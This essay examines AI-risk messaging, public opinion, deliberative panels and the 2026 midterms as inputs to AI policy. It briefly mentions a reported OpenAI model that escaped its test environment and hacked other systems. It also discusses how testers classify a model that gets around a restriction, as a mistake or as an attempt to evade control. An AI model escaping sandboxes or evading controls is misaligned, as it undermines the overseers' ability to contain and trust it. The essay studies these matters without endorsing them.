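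In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

This method ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could have persuaded many people. It also measures what people say about a message, which is a poor guide to what they will do. Researchers who tested AI persuasion found no evidence that its effects on attitudes correlated with its effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition.

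Trippenbach and colleagues openly aim to mobilise the public. They think messages about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They therefore recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that such stories can make people overestimate how common the harm is.

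Campaigners can defend telling a true and terrible story, but telling it without saying how often such things happen creates the kind of mistake that risk communication is supposed to correct. Someone who supports AI regulation because of that story also hasn't formed a view on whether engineers could stop a future system.

By the summer of 2026, campaigners had more concrete material on loss of control. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, before turning to future catastrophes. The firm found this order worked with conservative and liberal men and women in its focus groups.

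### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In a 2023 editorial that Price criticises, *Nature* called stories about existential risk fearmongering and urged people to discuss the risks AI already poses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such stories draw attention away from present harms. Its three experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Different groups saw five headlines about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none.

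Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

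A few alarming headlines probably don't make individuals forget about present harms. But they may draw governments and funders away from those harms, because a regulator with ten staff can't assign all of them to both problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For example, ChatGPT could have caused both the talk of extinction and the increased investment in AI that critics attribute to it.

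Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 26% of Americans disagreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. When the researchers asked people who disagreed why, 36% said other things were more important, often climate change. More information about AI might not change their minds, because they may already accept that the risk exists.

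### Why campaigners can't cite the opinions they create

Suppose a campaign persuades most of a country that AI will escape control, then cites a poll showing that most of the country agrees. The poll is evidence for the claim only if the campaign would have been less likely to succeed if the claim were false. If clever messages would have worked equally well either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and someone who thought the claim was 5% likely before seeing the poll should still think so.

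Campaigners could reasonably reply that people aren't so easily led and that true claims are easier to sell, but a successful campaign may still be only weak evidence for its claim. Suppose a campaign has an 80% chance of succeeding if its claim is true and a 70% chance if it's false. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.14 and raises a 5% probability that the claim is true to about 5.7%. Failure has a ratio of 20/30, or 0.67, and lowers the 5% to about 3.4%. Anyone who cites a successful campaign as evidence for a claim therefore has to accept a failed one as evidence against it. When extinction messages did badly, Trippenbach and colleagues blamed human psychology and didn't become more doubtful about extinction. They may have been right, but then a later success wouldn't be evidence of the danger either.

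Message testing makes the problem worse. If a campaign tests 18 messages and broadcasts the most effective one, that message may not be the most accurate. Its arguments can still be good evidence, and readers should judge them on their merits.

The same applies to advertising by AI companies. In the earlier example, public calm lowered a 5% estimate to 1.3%. If the calm came from advertisements that would have worked just as well for dangerous AI, the estimate stays at 5%. A company that spends heavily on reassuring people can't then cite their lack of worry as evidence that its products are safe. When campaigners and companies both advertise, polls may mostly reflect which side spent more.

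The resulting opinions are still politically important, and people are entitled to act on them. Communicators who also want to use public opinion as evidence should collect it before their campaign starts. They can ask people what they have noticed about AI, publish the answers, and leave a random group out of the campaign for comparison, though even that group will have seen the news.

### A procedure for communicators

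1. **Ask before telling.** Start with open questions such as "What, if anything, could go wrong with AI?", because naming a danger can create concern about it. Ask what people have seen for themselves and pass on anything specific, such as a fault they can reproduce.

2. **Work out what people need to decide.** A parent choosing a chatbot and a voter judging a law need different facts. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, points out that people never choose between risks alone. They choose between options, each with its own risks and benefits, so explain the alternatives and who is responsible for each.

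3. **Say which part is uncertain.** Separate what has happened from what specialists predict, and explain why they disagree. Then ask whether the decision would change if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. If outside testing of AI systems would be worth its cost at either 0.4% or 3%, voters don't have to settle which is right.

4. **Give small probabilities in one format.** Keep the same period and the same denominator, since people's answers can change enormously with the format. For example: "In a 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 30 in 1,000. The median superforecaster put it at about 4 in 1,000. Nobody has a tested way to tell which is closer." Avoid saying only that a risk has doubled, which could mean a rise from one in a million to two in a million.

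5. **Be careful with comparisons.** Telling people that AI is less risky than driving suggests that they ought to accept it. Slovic and two colleagues wrote a guide for managers of chemical plants that included a table of such comparisons, along with repeated warnings that using it could severely damage their credibility.

6. **Test understanding separately from concern.** In a pilot that *Effective AI Outreach* describes, 79% of people said they were more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after about three minutes of reading. That doesn't show what they learned. Ask people to explain the argument in their own words, to give the best objection to it, and to name something that would make them less worried.

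7. **Include messages that shouldn't work.** Give random groups the argument, the argument with its strongest objection, and an irrelevant text such as the one about music. If the irrelevant text raises concern as much as the argument does, the argument isn't what moved people. Also check whether people who started with a higher estimate than the one in the message moved down, and ask everyone again a few weeks later.

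## Using public views in decisions about AI

A government deciding whether to make AI companies delay training a stronger model must estimate how probable a disaster is without the delay and decide how much risk is tolerable given the delay's drawbacks. Public worry is weak evidence of how probable a disaster is. But how much risk to tolerate depends on what people value, and AI specialists have no special authority on that.

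### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50. If the loss has probability p, the expected loss without the precaution is 50p. The precaution is worth taking when 50p is greater than 1, that is, when p is above 2%. In general, the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert.

In an earlier example, a poll with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raised someone's probability of danger from 5% to about 7%. That shift makes no difference here, because both figures are above 2%. A different view of the loss can make a large difference:

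| Loss averted | Threshold | Worth it at 5%? | Worth it at 7%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | No | No |
| 17 | 5.9% | No | Yes |
| 50 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |

The poll changes the decision only for someone who puts the loss between about 14 and 20 units.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the size of a loss. Human extinction would kill eight billion people, but someone who also counts the people who would have lived later will put the loss far higher. People can disagree in the same way about how much harm a precaution would do. If rapid progress would prevent as many deaths from disease as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect, slowing AI could lead to more deaths.

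The rule is too simple in some ways. Few precautions avert the whole loss, and if this one removed only half of the danger, the threshold would double to 4%. The rule would also justify any precaution, however small the probability, if the loss were large enough. Many people reject that reasoning, and whether they are right to is also partly a question of values.

### Values inside the probability

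The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make value judgments in their work, so they can't just supply the probabilities and leave the values to the public. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly want more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

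Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that 3% is the right figure.

Heather Douglas made the argument more concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. Counting a borderline case as a tumour risks needless regulation, and not counting it risks harm to people's health. The pathologist makes that choice before anyone calculates a probability, so someone who sees only the final probability can't correct for it.

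People who test AI systems face similar choices. When a model gets around a restriction, the tester has to classify the event as a mistake or an attempt to evade control, and the record may fit both. Wrongly classifying it as evasion could delay a useful product, while wrongly classifying it as a mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous one. Jeffrey's advice still helps, because testers can publish how many records were doubtful and how the result would change if all of those were classified the other way. Lay people can't classify the records, but they can have a say in how cautious testers should be with doubtful ones.

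### Consent, competence and error

A surgeon knows more medicine than the patient but still needs the patient's permission, because the patient bears the risk. By the same reasoning, people who might lose control of a powerful AI system need something like permission from everyone else. But giving each person a veto would rule out driving, since every driver endangers strangers. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Asking the public is one way to find out whether people think the system is fair. But an American majority can't consent on behalf of Kenyans, so asking the public doesn't solve the whole problem.

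This argument would hold even if public worry carried no information about the risk. Other defenders of public input think it also improves decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political scientist Hélène Landemore argues that a group whose members think in different ways can outperform a group of the ablest individuals, who tend to get stuck at the same points. Her examples include the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up around knife fights sees that the stabbing doesn't fit the prosecution's story.

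Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks citizens can tell when trustworthy experts agree, makes a related case in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). She follows the philosopher John Dewey in treating democracy as a series of experiments. Citizens in different positions notice different problems. Officials try a policy and learn from elections, protests and the press when it fails. One of her examples is forestry programmes in South Asia that excluded women, although women gathered much of the firewood and knew things about the forest that the men in charge did not.

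Both arguments apply only partly to AI. Varied participants help when they bring relevant knowledge, and lay people know more about how companies and regulators behave than about how training shapes a model. Dewey's experiments depend on being able to correct mistakes. Voters can replace a bad rule about chatbots at the next election, but they couldn't reverse a permanent loss of control over AI. This is a reason to consult people before a decision becomes irreversible.

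The economist Bryan Caplan thinks voters' errors don't cancel out, even in large numbers, because too many voters make the same ones. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) compares the answers of 1,510 Americans and 250 economists to a 1996 survey about the economy. The public was much more inclined, for example, to blame economic problems on technology that displaces workers. Caplan finds that voters consistently underestimate the benefits of saving labour and are too gloomy about the economy in general. He thinks these errors persist because a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses nothing by being wrong. If he is right, many voters would be hostile to AI whatever its merits.

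Landemore replies that economists are a doubtful standard of truth on disputed questions, and that public debate can correct shared errors. Caplan had tried to answer the first objection by adjusting for economists' income, job security and politics, and much of the gap between their views and the public's remained. His argument that voters have little incentive to think carefully applies less to a small panel. A panellist among 200 who has to defend an opinion to the others has more reason to think about it than a voter among 150 million.

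The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent decisions. A jury that ignored the evidence would wrong the defendant, and he thinks an ignorant electorate similarly wrongs the people it governs. He is therefore willing to consider giving better-informed citizens more political power. But his principle also counts against leaving decisions about AI to specialists or company executives, since none of them has shown competence at predicting loss of control over AI systems.

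People don't need technical knowledge to know what they value, which might partly answer Brennan, but they do need some facts before their values can guide a decision. Someone who has no idea of the downsides of a six-month delay can't sensibly say whether it is worth having. The usual ways of consulting the public differ greatly in how many facts they provide.

### Four ways to ask

| Method | What officials can learn | What they can't learn |
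|---|---|---|
| Poll | What people think without studying the matter | What they would think after hearing the costs |
| Open consultation | Specific problems and proposals | How common those views are |
| Election | Whom people authorise to decide | Which issue decided their votes |
| Deliberative panel | What a cross-section of people thinks after study | Whether everyone else would agree |

Open consultations reach few people. Australia, Colombia and the United States each invited citizens to comment on AI risk and policy. In each country less than 1% of the population responded, and officials appeared to take little notice of those who did. A low response is a serious problem if officials present the responses as the will of the people. It need not matter if they want information, since one accurate report of a fault is more useful than many copies of the same letter.

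A briefed survey is an inexpensive compromise between a poll and a panel. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) gave respondents a briefing on AI policy and strong arguments for and against each option before asking for a recommendation. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the text. Respondents also rated every proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". That scale suits decisions about risk because it measures what people would tolerate as well as what they would prefer. Some respondents have heard almost nothing about the subject before a briefing. In a later questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) found that 35% of Americans, and half of independents, had heard little or nothing about concerns over AI.

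### What happens when panels study AI

A deliberative panel is a group of citizens, chosen to resemble the population, who study a question with a balanced briefing before giving their views. A forerunner for AI was Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. As Tech Policy Press recounts, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered 1,000 Americans to draft a constitution, a set of written principles for an AI model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements online and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic found that the result overlapped by about half with its own constitution, and that a model trained on the public version showed less social bias. The exercise showed that public input could change a model, but it provided little evidence about how studying AI affects people's worry about it, because participants mainly voted on short statements.

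Researchers need a control group to measure how much deliberation changes people's views. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,108. Suppose concern falls from 60% to 50% among participants, but from 60% to 56% in the control group. Deliberation then explains only 6 of the 10 points, and something else, such as the news, explains the other 4.

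In October 2025 Stanford University ran a panel on Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help to make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The margin of error from random sampling alone would be about 7 points for 202 people and about 14 points for 52, so panels of this size could easily miss a modest change in opinion, though they can detect a large one.

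A month later, the same laboratory held a forum on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States and India, received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. During the discussions they became open to some of these riskier uses if the agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action.

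The panellists started by distrusting a whole class of uses and ended by wanting particular controls on them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports the same pattern, though neither summary gives the size of the shift. More than a thousand people in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* shared the initial caution and were reluctant to let AI act independently for them.

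These panels discussed chatbots, decision-making algorithms and agents under a user's control, so their results can't show whether studying AI that nobody can stop would make people more or less worried about it.

A South Korean panel on nuclear power gives some idea of how study affects views of a dreaded technology. In 2017, 471 citizens spent about a month considering whether to finish two half-built reactors. At the start, 36.6% of people surveyed wanted to finish them, 27.6% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. At the end, the panel favoured finishing them by 59.5% to 40.5%. This was close to the initial split among people with an opinion, 57% of whom had supported finishing the reactors. Study mostly helped undecided people make up their minds, and they divided in roughly the same way as everyone else. Support for finishing the reactors didn't mean that people had stopped worrying,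 since a majority of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly that would come much closer to the question of loss of control. It would represent the whole of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each may settle for a hare if he fears that the others will leave. Similarly, companies and countries might prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because they don't trust each other. Outside evaluators could check who was slowing down, but Landemore and Tang think a rival government wouldn't trust evaluators whom the companies had engaged and who judged them by the companies'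 own standards. They therefore see a need for a witness that all sides find credible.

A citizens' assembly could say what pace of AI development people would accept, and it might be harder to dismiss as an industry front. But it couldn't verify what was happening inside a data centre, and the US and Chinese governments, which barely trust each other on this matter, would have to trust a new institution.

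### How a briefing can decide the answer

Panellists' errors are correlated when they all read the same briefing. If 503 people agree after reading it, they may have learned something true, or they may all have absorbed its writer's opinion. A briefing that quoted only the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk would probably leave a panel calmer than one that quoted only Hubinger's, though both quotations would be accurate.

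The choice of questions can have as much influence. According to Meta, the forum on agents was guided by the questions of how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will build agents. A panellist might have concluded that some kinds of agent shouldn't exist, but neither question prompted that answer. The sponsors included Meta, Microsoft and four other companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

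Stanford had academics and nonprofit organisations check the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them joined the panels of experts. This makes factual errors less likely, but reviewers can approve every sentence of a briefing that leaves out an important option. A better test would have two opposing teams each write a briefing, then give the two briefings to different discussion groups. Similar conclusions across the groups would be more credible, while differences would show officials how much the result depended on who wrote the briefing.

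### The midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and people soon disagreed about what voters had meant. Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress with a bill on AI guardrails, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed such guardrails. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the newsletter Transformer, concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

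Polls from the 2026 elections can make AI look like a major issue for voters or a minor one. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions an NBC poll from shortly before the election in which only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. The second question allowed only one answer, so these results don't conflict. Neither poll shows how many people voted differently because of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but they still mostly voted Republican.

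Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. That figure is informative only when compared with the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also about 87%, supporting AI made no difference. The swing against Republicans would have unseated many of the 15 anyway.

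The results of campaign spending are no easier to interpret. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, The Next Web, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by the industry's campaign groups lost. All 11 candidates targeted by two groups critical of the industry also lost, according to Gage. But groups can choose races that are already nearly decided. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes this point about the industry's groups, which went undefeated in races they were always going to win.

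Local ballot measures provide much clearer evidence, because each was only about data centres. Of 41 measures, Reason counts 39 that went against data centres, and Gage counts 40. According to Reason, voters' main concern was electricity prices. The results are therefore good evidence that people in those places didn't want data centres, but almost no evidence about whether AI will escape control.

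The national campaign also focused mainly on issues other than loss of control. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), calls AI a newly prominent issue and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's safety. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hashim thinks Congress may soon pass a bill requiring tests and approval for the most powerful models, though the president would still have to sign it.

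Votes that people cast partly over electricity bills may lead to a law about losing control of AI. That is legitimate, since voters elect representatives to decide many things that never came up in the campaign. But supporters of such a law should defend it with evidence about the danger and its costs. The election gives representatives the authority to pass the law, but it doesn't show that voters judged the danger to be real.

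### A procedure for decision-makers

Suppose officials are considering Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model helps to build the next one. They could proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the threshold before consulting anyone. If the wait costs 1 unit, removes a tenth of the danger and the loss would be 5,000 units, it pays when the danger is above 0.2%. The experts' median estimate of extinction from AI (3%) and the superforecasters' (0.38%) are both above that, so the wait would pay on either. If the loss were 1,000 units, the threshold would be 1%, and their disagreement would matter.

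2. Ask specialists how likely the danger is and how far a wait would reduce it. Ask the public how much delay is acceptable, which losses matter most and who should bear them. On whether companies would obey the rule, ask people who have worked in them or regulated them, and invite anyone else with specific evidence to send it in.

3. Match the method to the purpose. Use an open consultation to find problems that officials have missed, a poll to find out whether people would tolerate the rule, and a panel when the answer depends on facts that most people haven't had time to learn. Leave the final decision to people whom voters can remove.

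4. Put the cost in the question. For example: "Would you accept a 90-day wait before each new generation of AI if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 30 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000?" Ask a second random group the same question with 3 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000. If support is the same in both groups, people aren't responding to the numbers, and officials shouldn't calculate a threshold from their answers.

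5. Recruit panellists by lottery, pay them, and survey a control group at the same times. Have opponents of the rule as well as supporters write the briefing, and let panellists propose options that aren't on the list. Publish the briefing and the names of the funders.

6. Announce in advance which answers would change the decision, then publish what the public said and what officials did about it. They might report that 130 of 200 panellists accepted a 90-day wait, that the rule requires only 60 days because of the expected delay to medical research, and that the estimate of the danger came from specialists.
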